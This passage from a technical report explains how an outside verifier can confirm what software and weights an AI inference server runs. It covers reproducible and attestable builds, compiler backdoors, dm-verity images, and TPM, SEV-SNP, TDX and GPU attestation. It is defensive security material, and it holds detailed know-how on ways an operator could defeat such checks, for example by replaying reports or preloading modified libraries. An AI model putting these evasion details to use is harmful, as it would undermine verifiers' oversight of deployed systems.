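The operator can make rebuilding easier by compiling vLLM and PyTorch itself in a fixed environment and giving the verifier complete build instructions. The verifier then has to reproduce that build instead of the vendor's. However, the operator has to repeat the work for every update and loses the benefit of running the same binaries as everyone else.

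It makes sense to start with the components that many others depend on. In the stack of 48 projects described earlier, Cesarano and Monperrus found that 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of directly chosen code belonged to components that serve every layer of the system. A compromise in one of these components can spread to every layer.

### Why several people should rebuild

In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a company that makes network-management software, the attackers broke into the build server and added malicious code during compilation. The code was never in the source repository, so reviewers could not find it there, and the company distributed the altered software to its customers as a normal update. Hugenroth and colleagues report that only a forensic inspection of the build machines revealed the change.

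If the build was reproducible, a second build on an unaffected machine would have given a different digest. Someone independent of the publisher should do the rebuild, because if the publisher repeats it on the same compromised server, the malicious code goes in again and the digests match.

With several rebuilders, a verifier can require at least m of n rebuilders to report the same digest before accepting a file. To get a malicious file accepted, an attacker must then compromise the publisher's build and m rebuilders. If m is three and there are five rebuilders, the attacker must compromise three of them, but a legitimate update is blocked if any three are offline. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration of this method for Debian. Before each installation, repro-threshold requests signed confirmation from two rebuilders, and it refuses the package if the package or any of its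 dependencies lacks confirmation.

Few such rebuilders exist. Levsen counts five or six for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He runs the best-known Debian service, and asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) proposes a shared database for Nix where many people can report their build results. For AI software, a regulator or an auditing firm could run its own rebuilder so that it wouldn't have to trust anyone else's report.

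Agreement among rebuilders is weaker evidence if the same compromise could affect all of them. For example, they may all use one cloud provider, or install the same malicious dependency, such as LiteLLM 1.82.8, from the lock file.

### When every rebuilder has the same bad compiler

A compiler is itself a compiled program, so it can carry a back door that its source code doesn't contain. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984. The attack has four steps:

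1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the login program and adds a secret password to it.
2. The attacker adds another change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, which produces a malicious compiler.
4. The attacker restores the original source code and distributes the malicious compiler.

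From then on, the source of both the compiler and the login program is clean, but every new compiler built with the malicious one inherits the back door. Rebuilding doesn't expose it, because ten people who independently start from this compiler will get identical login programs with the same secret password.

One reply, which the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published in 2005, is diverse double-compiling. It needs the source code of the suspect compiler, written s here, and an unrelated compiler, T, that can compile it. Let A be the suspect compiler in compiled form, and let c(X, s) mean the output when compiler X compiles s. The verifier makes three builds:

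- B<sub>1</sub> = c(T, s)
- B<sub>2</sub> = c(B<sub>1</sub>, s)
- A′ = c(A, s)

T and A generate different machine code, so B<sub>1</sub> and A′ will normally differ. But if T compiles the source faithfully, B<sub>1</sub> does what the source code says, and so does A if it has not been tampered with. Two compilers that behave identically must produce identical output from identical input, so B<sub>2</sub> should equal A′. If A contains Thompson's back door, A′ will contain it too, but B<sub>2</sub> won't. T can have other flaws, as long as it doesn't contain a matching attack on this compiler. The method works only if the compiler's own build is reproducible, since otherwise B<sub>2</sub> and A′ could differ even without a back door.

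Another approach, bootstrappable builds, avoids relying on existing compilers. The builder starts with a program of a few hundred bytes, small enough for a person to check by hand, and uses it to build a slightly more capable tool. That tool builds the next, until the chain reaches a full compiler. GNU Mes, a small Scheme interpreter and C compiler, is one of the intermediate stages. Bootstrapping removes the existing compiler from the trusted computing base, but people still have to review the source of every stage, and the processor that runs the chain could be malicious.

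Neither reply covers all of vLLM, because part of its code is compiled with NVIDIA's GPU compiler, whose source isn't public. A verifier can pin that compiler by its digest so that every rebuilder uses the same copy, but then they all rely on a compiler they can't check against its source, which is the situation Thompson warned about.

### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues, at Cambridge and Linz, propose a method that doesn't need identical output. The software's publisher compiles it once, inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a statement of which source went in and which file came out. They call this an attestable build. Their prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, and works as follows:

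1. A program on the host server starts a fresh enclave from a public image, whose measurements anyone can calculate in advance.
2. A small observer program in the enclave opens a sandbox, a closed-off area for the build.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their commit hash to the observer. This happens before any of the project's own code runs, and the observer accepts a commit hash only once.
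4. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the digest of the finished file.
5. The observer asks the hardware to sign the image's measurements, the commit hash and the output digest together.
6. The host publishes the signed statement in a transparency log and destroys the enclave.

The sandbox is necessary because build scripts can run any command. Without it, a malicious script could replace the recorded commit hash with the hash of a harmless version. The output digest needs less protection, since a user who downloads the file will hash it and notice if the recorded digest is false.

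To test the system, Hugenroth and colleagues built five Debian packages that nobody had yet managed to make reproducible, including the text editor Neovim. They also built xz-utils and a cryptographic library, as well as two very large projects, the Linux kernel (version 6.8.0) and the Clang compiler. Even Clang needed no changes to its source code or build scripts.

Starting an enclave and preparing the build took about 42 seconds, which a build service could mostly avoid by keeping enclaves ready. Builds took about 14 percent longer in the default configuration and up to 68 percent longer with a stricter sandbox. The overhead varied by project. Neovim took 185 seconds to build on an ordinary server but 167 in the enclave, probably because the enclave keeps its files in memory. With the stricter sandbox, it took 312 seconds. These delays hardly matter for a vendor that releases software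 every few weeks.

The signed statement has a gap when a build downloads other packages as it runs, as the builds of the Rust programs in the test did. The commit hash identifies those packages only if the repository pins them by digest. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes their company's build system, which closes the gap by requiring a lock file with a digest for every dependency. Kettle combines these digests with those of the source and the compiler in a Merkle tree. The full record of the build contains the tree's root, and the hardware signs a digest of that record. But Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox, so a malicious build script runs in the same virtual machine as the program that writes the record.

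Users of either system also need to know that the build image isn't malicious, since its publisher could supply a malicious one with a matching reference value. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image reproducible but leave this to future work. Arko and Asad say that Kettle's image is already reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it and calculate the expected measurement.

Attestable builds replace trust in the build server with trust in the hardware's maker. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon designs the hardware, signs the statements and runs the cloud, so a verifier who distrusts Amazon gains little. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest AMD's equivalent as a possible improvement, and Kettle runs on AMD and Intel processors.

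The two papers also disagree about physical attacks. Hugenroth and colleagues write that memory encryption resists even probes between the processor and its memory. Arko and Asad say such probes can break the hardware's guarantees, and Kettle is not meant to stop them. It is safer for a verifier to assume that Arko and Asad are right, especially when the operator compiles its own software on servers it owns.

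### Choosing between the two methods

| | Reproducible build | Attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| Effort for the developer | High: remove every cause of variation, in the dependencies too, and keep them out | Low: small changes to the build configuration |
| Effort for the verifier | Rebuild the software, or find rebuilders to rely on | Check a signature and a few digests |
| What the verifier must trust | At least one rebuilder, and the tools that all of them share | The hardware maker, the build image and the compiler |
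| Closed source code | Outsiders can't repeat the build | The method works, but somebody must still review the source |
| Releases that already exist | Anyone can try a rebuild if the inputs survive | Too late: the evidence has to come from the original build |
| Typical false alarm | A harmless difference, such as a timestamp | An unfamiliar measurement after a firmware or image update |
| Worst failure | A shared compiler adds the same back door to every copy | An attacker breaks the hardware's protection and signs false statements |

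For PyTorch and vLLM, attestable builds look more practical than reproducible builds in the short run. Debian took about twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and AI libraries change much faster than most Debian packages. But the publisher has to adopt attestable builds, because an operator who downloads today's vLLM wheel can't add the missing attestation afterwards.

Hugenroth and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running the same reproducible build in three enclaves, each on hardware from a different maker. If all three outputs match, the result is sound as long as at least one maker's hardware is trustworthy, and the verifier doesn't have to know which. However, the developers again have to make the build reproducible, and a bad compiler would still affect all three outputs.

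### Where the source runs out

Outsiders can rebuild only the layers whose source they have. For the closed parts of the example server, such as cuBLAS and the GPU firmware, the verifier can only compare each file's digest with one from its maker. Only NVIDIA could run attestable builds of these parts and let an auditor inspect the source in confidence.

The fine-tuned parameters are a separate case because they come from a training run, not a compiler. Hatta (2026) notes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that even publishing all the code, data and settings doesn't guarantee that someone else will get bit-identical parameters.

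## Building a system image that cannot change unnoticed

Even if a verifier rebuilds every package in the operator's lock file and all the digests match, the files on the server can still differ from those in the packages. For example, an administrator can edit a line in one of vLLM's Python files and restart the service, and the package list will still show vLLM 0.24.0.

Secure Boot, a feature that makes the firmware refuse unsigned boot software, doesn't prevent changes to the libraries and programs in the root file system. Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, explains that a standard installation typically has a signature only on the kernel, not on the root file system.

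An immutable image contains the whole system, which the operator assembles once on a build machine. Every server mounts the image read-only, and nobody installs or edits software on the servers. While a server runs, its kernel checks what it reads from the image against a digest the operator fixed in advance.

### How dm-verity checks each read

The usual tool for this is dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks a whole disk volume. It works equally well for an operating system and for a model's parameters, or weights. Suppose the weights fill a volume of 100 GiB. The operator prepares it as follows:

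1. Divide the volume into blocks of 4 KiB, which gives 26,214,400 data blocks.
2. Hash each block with SHA-256. Every digest is 32 bytes long.
3. Pack the digests into hash blocks, which are also 4 KiB. Each holds 4,096 / 32 = 128 digests.
4. Hash those blocks and pack their digests in the same way, until only one hash block is left.
5. Hash that last block to get the root digest.

This is a Merkle tree like the one described earlier, except that it joins digests in groups of 128 instead of pairs.

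| Level | Calculation | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| First hash level | 26,214,400 / 128 | 204,800 |
| Second | 204,800 / 128 | 1,600 |
| Third | 1,600 / 128 = 12.5, rounded up | 13 |
| Top | 13 digests fit in one block | 1 |
| All hash blocks | | 206,414 |

The hash blocks take up about 806 MiB, or 0.8 percent of the size of the weights. The root digest is still 32 bytes.

Two commands set this up (the digest here is invented):

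```sh
veritysetup format /dev/sdb1 /dev/sdb2
veritysetup create weights /dev/sdb1 /dev/sdb2 9b1d…
```

The first command builds the tree on a second partition and prints the root digest. The second creates a read-only device that returns only data matching that digest. The tool normally adds a random value, called a salt, to every hash, so two people must use the same salt to get the same root digest for the same volume.

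When vLLM reads a block from this device, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the hash stored in a hash block at the first level of the tree. It then hashes that hash block and checks the result against the second level, and so on up to the root digest. The kernel keeps hash blocks it has already checked in memory, so most reads don't require checking every level. If any comparison fails, vLLM gets an input/output error instead of the data.

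An operator who changes one parameter on the disk could also recompute the four hash blocks above it. Building the hash tree requires no secret, so the tree would still be consistent, but its root digest would change. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page therefore says the root digest has to come from a trusted source, because nothing else establishes authenticity.

A verifier needs to know which options were set as well as the root digest, because some options weaken the check. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a mismatch but still returns the bad data. With `check_at_most_once`, it checks each data block only on the first read, so it misses later changes to the disk while the server is running.

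### Making the root digest part of the boot measurement

The kernel performs the checks, so an operator could defeat them by starting a modified kernel that skips them. The operator could also keep the kernel and give it a different root digest. To rule out both, the boot measurement has to cover three things:

- the kernel
- the initial file system, a small set of programs in memory that finds and mounts the real root file system
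- the kernel command line, a line of text with start-up settings, including the root digest.

A unified kernel image combines all three in one file. Edgeless Systems, a company that adopted the format for its confidential-computing product Constellation, notes that the machine then loads and measures them together. A tool called `ukify` builds the file:

```sh
ukify build \
  --linux vmlinuz \
  --initrd initramfs.img \
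  --cmdline "roothash=9b1d…" \
  --output server.efi
```

Changing one byte in the root file system changes the root digest, which changes the command line and therefore the measurement of `server.efi`. The hardware has to hash only this small file at start-up, and it later signs the result. The measured kernel checks the many gigabytes on disk as the server reads them.

The kernel, initial RAM disk and command line don't have to be combined in a single file. COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images* describes the system image of an AI inference network, in which the firmware, the kernel and the remaining boot files are measured into separate registers on Intel processors. On AMD processors, the host can pass the three parts to a virtual machine separately, as long as the firmware compares them with digests that the launch measurement covers. NVIDIA FLARE's *CVM Base Image and Binary Building* requires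 firmware that supports this check, which is turned on with `kernel-hashes=on`.

Confidential Containers (2024), an open-source project, describes a simpler design that puts the whole operating system into the initial file system. The launch measurement then covers the whole system, so it needs no hash tree. This works for a virtual machine that needs few drivers, but the system occupies memory for as long as it runs, which would make this design a poor way to store 100 GiB of weights.

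A signature on the unified kernel image is weaker evidence than a measurement if the verifier distrusts the operator. Customers can generate their own keys and sign their own images, which Red Hat presents as an advantage. This protects the operator against intruders, but the operator can just as easily sign an image built to deceive the verifier. A measurement identifies the exact image regardless of who signed it.

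### What image-based systems enforce

Several Linux systems are called immutable, but some of them only guard against accidents.

NixOS, the Linux distribution built on Nix, keeps all its packages in a directory called the store and mounts it read-only. MyNixOS's *boot.nixStoreMountOpts* explains that the Nix service has to undo this mount to install packages. An administrator can also undo it, as shown by a test in NixOS's own code that remounts the store with an option the default settings forbid. The hashes in Nix's file paths don't reveal tampering, because Nix normally computes them from the build instructions, not the finished files.

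OSTree, which manages complete versions of an operating system much as Git manages source code, offers several levels of protection. Fedora's *Enabling composefs by default for Atomic Desktops* describes the original arrangement, a writable root directory with an "immutable" flag. The flag prevents accidental changes, but an administrator can clear it.

A newer component, composefs, can check every file. The kernel's fs-verity feature builds a separate Merkle tree for each file, but it covers only the contents and ignores names, permissions and the directory structure. *sealing with composefs* (2026) explains how composefs fills this gap:

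1. A small read-only image lists every directory and file, with its permissions and the expected digest of its contents.
2. A separate store holds the contents.
3. The kernel command line contains one digest, which identifies the small image.
4. When a program opens a file, the kernel compares the file's digest with the one in the list. It then checks each 4 KiB block as it reads it from the disk.

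With composefs, several system versions can share the same stored files, whereas dm-verity needs a separate fixed volume for each version. But the kernel doesn't enforce the composefs digests if the command line contains `composefs=?` before the digest instead of `composefs=`.

| System | What prevents or reveals a change | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|
| NixOS, default settings | A read-only mount, which an administrator can undo | Never |
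| OSTree without composefs | A flag against accidental changes | Never |
| OSTree with composefs, unsigned mode | The mounted files accept no writes, but an administrator can alter the stored copies | Never |
| Signed unified kernel image, ordinary root file system | A signature on the kernel, initial file system and command line | At boot only |
| OSTree with composefs, signed mode | A signature on the system version and a digest for every file | At boot, when a file is opened, and at each disk read |
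| Unified kernel image with a composefs digest | A digest for every file | When a file is opened and at each disk read |
| Unified kernel image with a dm-verity digest | A hash tree over the whole volume | At each disk read |

NixOS can also reach the last row. WilliButz's *nixos/repart-verity-store* adds an optional module that puts the store on a dm-verity volume and writes the volume's root digest into a unified kernel image.

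The composefs versions are less mature. The tool bootc installs operating systems from container images, and its documentation page *composefs backend* describes the feature as experimental and unsuitable for production. One known problem is that SELinux, a Linux access-control system, can't enforce its rules. Red Hat offers sealed images built this way as a technology preview in version 10.2 of its distribution. For a server that runs one fixed image, dm-verity is currently the safer choice.

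Even checking files at every read can't stop an administrator with full access from mounting other files over the verified ones. In *OCI is an antiquated format, not fit for modern security requirements*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, one objection to composefs is that an attacker could build a second volume with a malicious copy of the `ls` command and mount it over `/usr/bin/ls`. The malicious file would match its own digest, so the kernel would not reject it.

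One participant, bluca (2025), argues that the kernel should therefore check a signature on each volume, using keys that ordinary programs can't alter. dm-verity supports such signatures, and a kernel policy can also stop programs on unverified volumes from running. For the example server, the keys and the policy would have to be in the measured image, or the operator could add its own key. The image also shouldn't let anyone log in as an administrator.

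### Tinfoil's image as a worked case

Tinfoil, a US company, runs open-weight models in confidential virtual machines and publishes an unusually detailed description of its system image. What follows is based on the company's own claims.

According to Tinfoil's documentation, the image is a minimal version of Ubuntu, a widely used Linux distribution, with a reduced kernel. The company builds it from pinned inputs and says that anyone who follows its published instructions gets the same image, byte for byte. According to a customer story from Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher, Tinfoil uses mkosi, a tool that assembles system images from a distribution's packages. Ubuntu's snapshot service supplies the packages as they were on a chosen date, so a rebuild weeks later uses the same versions. Canonical has a commercial interest in the story, but a verifier can rebuild the image to test whether it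 comes out identical.

A configuration file lists the container images, the system image and the weights for each deployment. Tinfoil puts the file's digest on the kernel command line, and the machine checks the file against that digest as it starts.

The weights need a separate check because the machine loads them after the launch measurement. Tinfoil (2026) describes a tool called Modelwrap, which works as follows:

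1. It downloads a model from one exact Hugging Face commit and compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums.
2. It arranges the files in a fixed order and packs them into a read-only file system.
3. It builds a dm-verity tree and outputs the root digest.
4. The confidential virtual machine starts with that digest in its measured configuration.
5. When vLLM loads the model, the kernel checks every block. vLLM itself needs no changes.

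Tinfoil chose this over checking a signature on the files after download because a malicious host could alter the disk between the signature check and when vLLM reads the weights.

Preparing Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, took 13 minutes 25 seconds in Tinfoil's tests. Loading a model from a fast drive took about 80 percent longer with verification, but this delay occurs mainly at start-up. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the server no longer reads them from disk, so verification doesn't slow replies. Newer kernels should reduce the difference in loading time. Biggers (2025) reports in *dm-verity*, a kernel patch, that throughput for first reads from disk rose by roughly 35 percent, though he adds that the measurements vary a lot.

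For a public model, a verifier can download the same commit, run Modelwrap and compare root digests. The operator in the example has private fine-tuned weights, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Customers can still confirm that they get the same weights every time, but they can't learn from the digest which data or training run produced those weights.

Others have built similar images, such as openinertia's *Confer Image*, which combines Ubuntu, NVIDIA's drivers and vLLM on a dm-verity volume. openinertia says this image, too, is fully reproducible. Outside reviews are less common. The security firm zkSecurity audited dstack, a system that runs containers in confidential virtual machines on Intel processors, but recommended auditing several related components it had not reviewed.

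### What can still change

An immutable image fixes the files that a server starts with, but the server also writes files and receives new data. Configuration is often the largest gap in the image's coverage. Red Hat says its sealed images don't cover `/etc`, which holds settings, or `/var`, which holds data that programs write. The settings file `/etc/ld.so.preload` works much like the `LD_PRELOAD` variable described earlier, so an operator could put a modified library in `/var` and load it into vLLM by adding one line to that file.

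dm-verity also misses changes in memory, because it checks data only as it is read from disk. Python lets a running program replace its own functions, so a plug-in can change how vLLM behaves without modifying a file. A rule that blocks programs on unverified disks may not help either, since Python is an approved program that can read a script from anywhere.

The operator can close each gap more or less tightly:

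| What can change | Strict choice | Looser choice |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Leave out remote logins, debuggers and loadable kernel modules. Staff then have few ways to investigate a fault. | Allow logins and log each one. The verifier can't be sure what the administrator did. |
| Scratch disks | Use a disk in memory that is empty after every restart. This leaves less memory for the job. | Keep an encrypted disk. The host may be able to restore an older copy. |
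| Configuration | Put the settings in the image, or their digest on the command line. Every change then needs a new measurement. | Leave the settings writable and sign a record of them. The record is only as reliable as the program that writes it. |
| Downloaded code | Copy it into the image and block further downloads. Every update needs a new image. | Let a program in the image download files only if they match listed digests. The verifier must check that program and the list. |
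| GPU kernels compiled at run time | Compile them in advance and store them in the image. Each GPU model may need its own set, and some tuning is lost. | Compile them at each start with a compiler from the image, and record their digests. Two servers may still choose different kernels. |

Tinfoil mostly takes the strict approach to storage. Its disks are read-only, and temporary files go to a disk in memory. Customers can ask for encrypted storage that survives a restart, but Tinfoil acknowledges that the encryption doesn't prevent someone from restoring old contents. Tinfoil also excludes these volumes from the measurement, on the grounds that they hold data rather than code. That distinction holds only if no program in the image runs code stored on the volume, such as a Python script.

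A fine-tuning job needs some writable storage because it saves checkpoints, copies of the unfinished parameters from which it can resume after a crash. The training program can hash each checkpoint when saving it, then hash it again before resuming and compare the two digests. It should store the saved digests somewhere safer than the same disk, because anyone who can replace a checkpoint there can also replace its digest.

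For GPU kernels, compiling at start-up is often a reasonable compromise. The compiler and its input come from the measured image, so the operator can't easily insert its own kernel, as long as the cache starts empty and isn't left over from an earlier job. Apple's private AI cloud, which a later section covers, goes further and bans new code at run time.

### Debugging and urgent patches

Engineers normally diagnose a slow or crashing server by logging in, adding a few print statements and attaching a debugger. A strict image rules out all of this. In a TEE, the hardware restricts them further. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference lists breakpoints, traces and performance counters among the disabled features. The operator has to decide in advance which logs the image will produce, and those logs must not leak customers' data.

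A common solution is a second image for debugging. The sealed test images in *Sealed Fedora Atomic Desktop bootable container images* have an administrator account without a password and a remote-login service that is on by default. The announcement warns against using them in production. Such an image can pass every dm-verity or composefs check while giving anyone who logs in full control. Its measurement differs from the production image's, so the verifier must check that the list of accepted measurements excludes it.

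Patching also takes longer. If vLLM's developers publish an urgent security fix, the administrator of an ordinary server can install it in minutes. NixOS's *Building Images via systemd-repart* notes that the usual way to update an immutable system is to replace the entire image. The operator has to build and test a new image, give the verifier the new measurement, and restart every server. Keeping the weights on their own volume leaves their hash tree and root digest unchanged, but each server still has to load them again.

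During the update, some servers run the old image and others the new one, so the verifier has to accept both measurements. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the operator may have to choose between shutting the service down and running an image that the verifier hasn't yet examined.

After a patch, the old image still has a valid signature and will still start. OSTree can use a new signing key for each build, so that a patched initial file system won't start an older, vulnerable set of programs. But an operator can still start the complete old image, with its own initial file system. The verifier can detect this only by removing the old measurement from its accepted list and checking which image each server started.

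## Proving which image a machine started

A modified system can report any version, so the record of which image a server started has to come from hardware or from firmware that runs before the image.

### Secure boot and measured boot

With secure boot, the firmware checks the signature on the next program and refuses to run it unless a trusted key signed it. With measured boot, each program hashes the next one, stores the hash in protected hardware and then starts that next program, even if it is malicious.

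Secure boot protects an honest operator from intruders, but the server's owner can switch it off or add their own key. Secure boot alone gives a remote verifier no proof of whether the owner has done so. Measured boot leaves evidence that the verifier can check. It normally also records the secure boot settings and the list of trusted keys, so the verifier can confirm that secure boot was on.

On ordinary servers, the protected hardware is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in almost all business laptops and servers. It has a set of registers for measurements. Software can't write a value of its choice into them during start-up. It can only send the TPM a measurement, and the TPM then calculates:

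new register = H(old register ‖ measurement)

Suppose three measurements go into one register in turn: the firmware (F), the bootloader (B) and the kernel (K). The register starts at zero.

- R<sub>1</sub> = H(0 ‖ F)
- R<sub>2</sub> = H(R<sub>1</sub> ‖ B)
- R<sub>3</sub> = H(R<sub>2</sub> ‖ K)

The table gives the register's value after each step in three different boots, with invented digests. B* is a malicious bootloader.

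| Measurements, in order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, B, K | `4e…` | `a7…` | `19…` |
| F, K, B | `4e…` | `c2…` | `83…` |
| F, B*, K | `4e…` | `5b…` | `e0…` |

The order matters because each step hashes the new measurement together with the result of all earlier ones. Swapping B and K changes the input to the second hash, so that hash and every later one change too.

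B* can't erase its own measurement either. The firmware measures B* before starting it, so the register already contains `5b…` when B* gets control. B* can send the TPM more measurements, but to return the register to `a7…` it would have to find a value x for which H(`5b…` ‖ x) = `a7…`. With SHA-256, that would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. Restarting the server resets the register to zero, but the firmware then measures B* again.

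This argument holds only if the first program in the chain sends the TPM accurate values. An operator who replaced the earliest firmware could make it send the expected values of F, B and K while starting something else. Some Intel servers reduce this risk with Boot Guard, which checks the earliest firmware before the processor runs it.

The verifier gets the result by asking the TPM for a quote, a signature over both the register values and a number the verifier has just chosen. Linux Plumbers Conference's *What does Remote Attestation buy you* explains that somebody else has to check the quote because an operating system that may be compromised can't be trusted to judge its own registers.

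In the cloud, a virtual machine usually gets a virtual TPM, software that imitates the chip. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, points out that whoever compromises the software hosting a virtual TPM also compromises the TPM. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence about that software.

### What AMD and Intel measure at launch

A confidential virtual machine doesn't rely on the host's TPM for its launch measurement. On AMD processors with SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for such machines, a small separate processor on the chip builds the measurement. The hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines, loads the initial memory one page at a time. For each page of 4 KiB, the security processor updates a launch digest. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives the rule, slightly simplified here:

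new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ SHA-384(page contents) ‖ page type ‖ permissions ‖ address)

This works like the TPM's rule, but it also covers where each page goes in memory, so a dishonest host can't load the right pages in the wrong places.

For some page types, the formula uses zeros instead of a digest of the contents. These include "unmeasured" pages and the CPUID page, a table of processor features that the host supplies. The launch digest shows that the host added such a page, and where, but not what was in it. AMD's firmware checks the CPUID values for settings that would make the virtual machine insecure. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, this check helps only if the kernel uses the checked table at every stage of start-up.

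The measured pages normally hold the virtual machine's own firmware and the digests of the kernel, the initial file system and the command line. The digests are optional, but without them the measurement identifies the virtual firmware and not the kernel. *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, from the manual of the hypervisor QEMU, gives a measurement formula for an earlier SEV generation that leaves the digest part empty if the operator doesn't use them. Including the digests also extends the measurement to the disk, because the command line contains the dm-verity root digest.

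Intel's equivalent, TDX, uses a launch measurement for the initial memory, which usually contains only the virtual firmware, and four runtime registers for later measurements. These registers follow the same rule as a TPM's. Before starting the kernel, the virtual firmware measures it into one of them, and later software can add more entries. The kernel's measurement is therefore reliable only if the virtual firmware can be trusted, which the verifier checks through the launch measurement.

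| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Measured at launch | Virtual firmware, initial processor state and, if switched on, digests of the kernel, initial file system and command line | Usually the virtual firmware |
| Measured later | Nothing, unless the image includes a virtual TPM | Firmware settings, kernel, command line and later events, in four registers |
| Data chosen inside the virtual machine | 512 bits | 512 bits |
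| Also in the report | Debug setting, firmware versions, usually a chip number | Debug setting, firmware versions |
| Who signs | The security processor, with a key that AMD certifies | An Intel program in its own protected area, with a key that Intel's certificates cover |
| Absent from the measurement | The host's BIOS and operating system, and whatever the virtual machine downloads later | The same, unless software inside the virtual machine records its downloads in a runtime register |

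AMD's firmware derives the signing key from a secret unique to the chip and from the versions of the chip's security firmware and microcode. The firmware can derive keys for its own version and older ones, but not newer ones. An attacker who exploits a flaw in old firmware therefore can't sign reports as if the chip had the corrected version.

Cloud providers can use a key other than the chip's own, derived from a secret that AMD keeps for each provider. A signature with that key shows that the report came from one of the provider's machines. A verifier who needs to identify a particular processor should ask for a report signed with the chip's own key, or at least check that the host hasn't replaced the chip number in the report with zeros.

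### The verifier's checklist

Suppose the operator has moved its vLLM service into a confidential virtual machine on a newer server, with AMD processors and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. The verifier checks the virtual machine in six steps:

1. Send a fresh nonce, a random number that the verifier hasn't used before. Without one, the operator could save a report from a day when the approved image was running and send it again whenever anyone asked.
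2. Receive the signed report itself, with its certificates. A verifier who accepts a message such as "attestation passed" is relying on the operator's word again.
3. Check the signature, follow the certificates up to the manufacturer's root certificate, and look for revoked keys. Without the certificates, the operator could sign a false report with a key it had made itself. Without the revocation check, it could use a key stolen from a real chip.
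4. Check the firmware versions and the debug setting. Otherwise the operator could run the approved image on firmware with a known hole, or read and change the image's memory through the debugging commands.
5. Compare the measurement with the reference values. Without this step, any software at all would pass, provided it ran on genuine hardware.
6. Check that the report contains the nonce and the key that protects the current connection. If it doesn't, the report may describe a different machine.

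When checking the certificate, the verifier must reject any report with zeros in place of the signature, because the host can switch off signing and AMD's firmware will still produce a report. Signing keys can also be stolen. Researchers have extracted them for both AMD's and Intel's technologies with a $1,000 device attached to the memory bus, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026). The same post lists a 2022 finding that machines with known flaws still counted as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws. A verifier may therefore want to set stricter minimum versions than the manufacturer does.

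AMD's report has several version fields because the host can replace the firmware while virtual machines are running. The host may install new firmware provisionally and later return to the last version it committed to. It can also choose an older version for deriving the signing key, but not one newer than the installed version. The verifier should therefore set a minimum for the current version, the committed version and the version at launch.

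The debug setting needs its own check because it isn't an input to the launch digest. An operator could start the approved image with debugging allowed, and the digest would still match.

Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* gives an example of the last step. The virtual machine creates a key pair for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. It then requests a report in which the 512 bits of free data contain a digest of the nonce and the TLS public key:

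report data = H(nonce ‖ TLS public key)

The verifier calculates the same digest using the key from its own connection. If it checked only the nonce, the operator could forward the nonce to an unmodified server, return that server's genuine report, and answer the customer from a modified server.

The binding also depends on the measured image. The signature proves that the 512 bits came from the virtual machine in the report, but not which program inside it chose them. An administrator who can log in could request a report for a key held elsewhere or copy the private key out of the virtual machine. The verifier has to confirm that the image prevents both.

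A report that passes every step doesn't rule out attacks on the hardware or the protocol. In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) found that messages between a virtual machine and AMD's security processor aren't tied to a particular platform, and described how this can compromise the integrity of reports. The manufacturers' guarantees also exclude physical access, and a report can't show whether the server is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's workbench. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses this problem and proposes tying each confidential virtual machine to a known host through measurements in a virtual TPM.

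A person or program also has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that standardised the TPM, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that storing results in a log nobody reads does nothing for security. A customer's program can refuse to send data until the check passes. A model's owner can go further by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to an approved image, as in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. This works when a company runs its model on somebody else's servers. An operator that already has its own weights unencrypted doesn't need the key, so a regulator can't control it by withholding the key.

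### Adding the GPU

The CPU's report doesn't cover the GPUs, which do most of the model's arithmetic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a protected area on the CPU decrypts the data, re-encrypts it and sends it to the GPU. Both devices handle unencrypted data, so the verifier needs evidence about both.

According to NVIDIA, each of its GPUs with this feature contains a private signing key, fused into the chip at manufacture, which software, firmware and the host can never read. The check works much like the one for the processor:

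1. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU returns a signed report with measurements of its firmware and settings.
3. The verifier follows the certificates to NVIDIA's root and checks for revocation.
4. It fetches reference integrity manifests, which are signed files of expected measurements, for the declared driver and video BIOS versions.
5. It compares the measurements and confirms that confidential mode is on and debugging is off.

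The verifier can send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's. The verifier can also run the comparison on its own computer, which avoids relying on NVIDIA's online service. It still relies on NVIDIA to make the chip, certify its key, write the closed firmware and supply the manifests of expected measurements.

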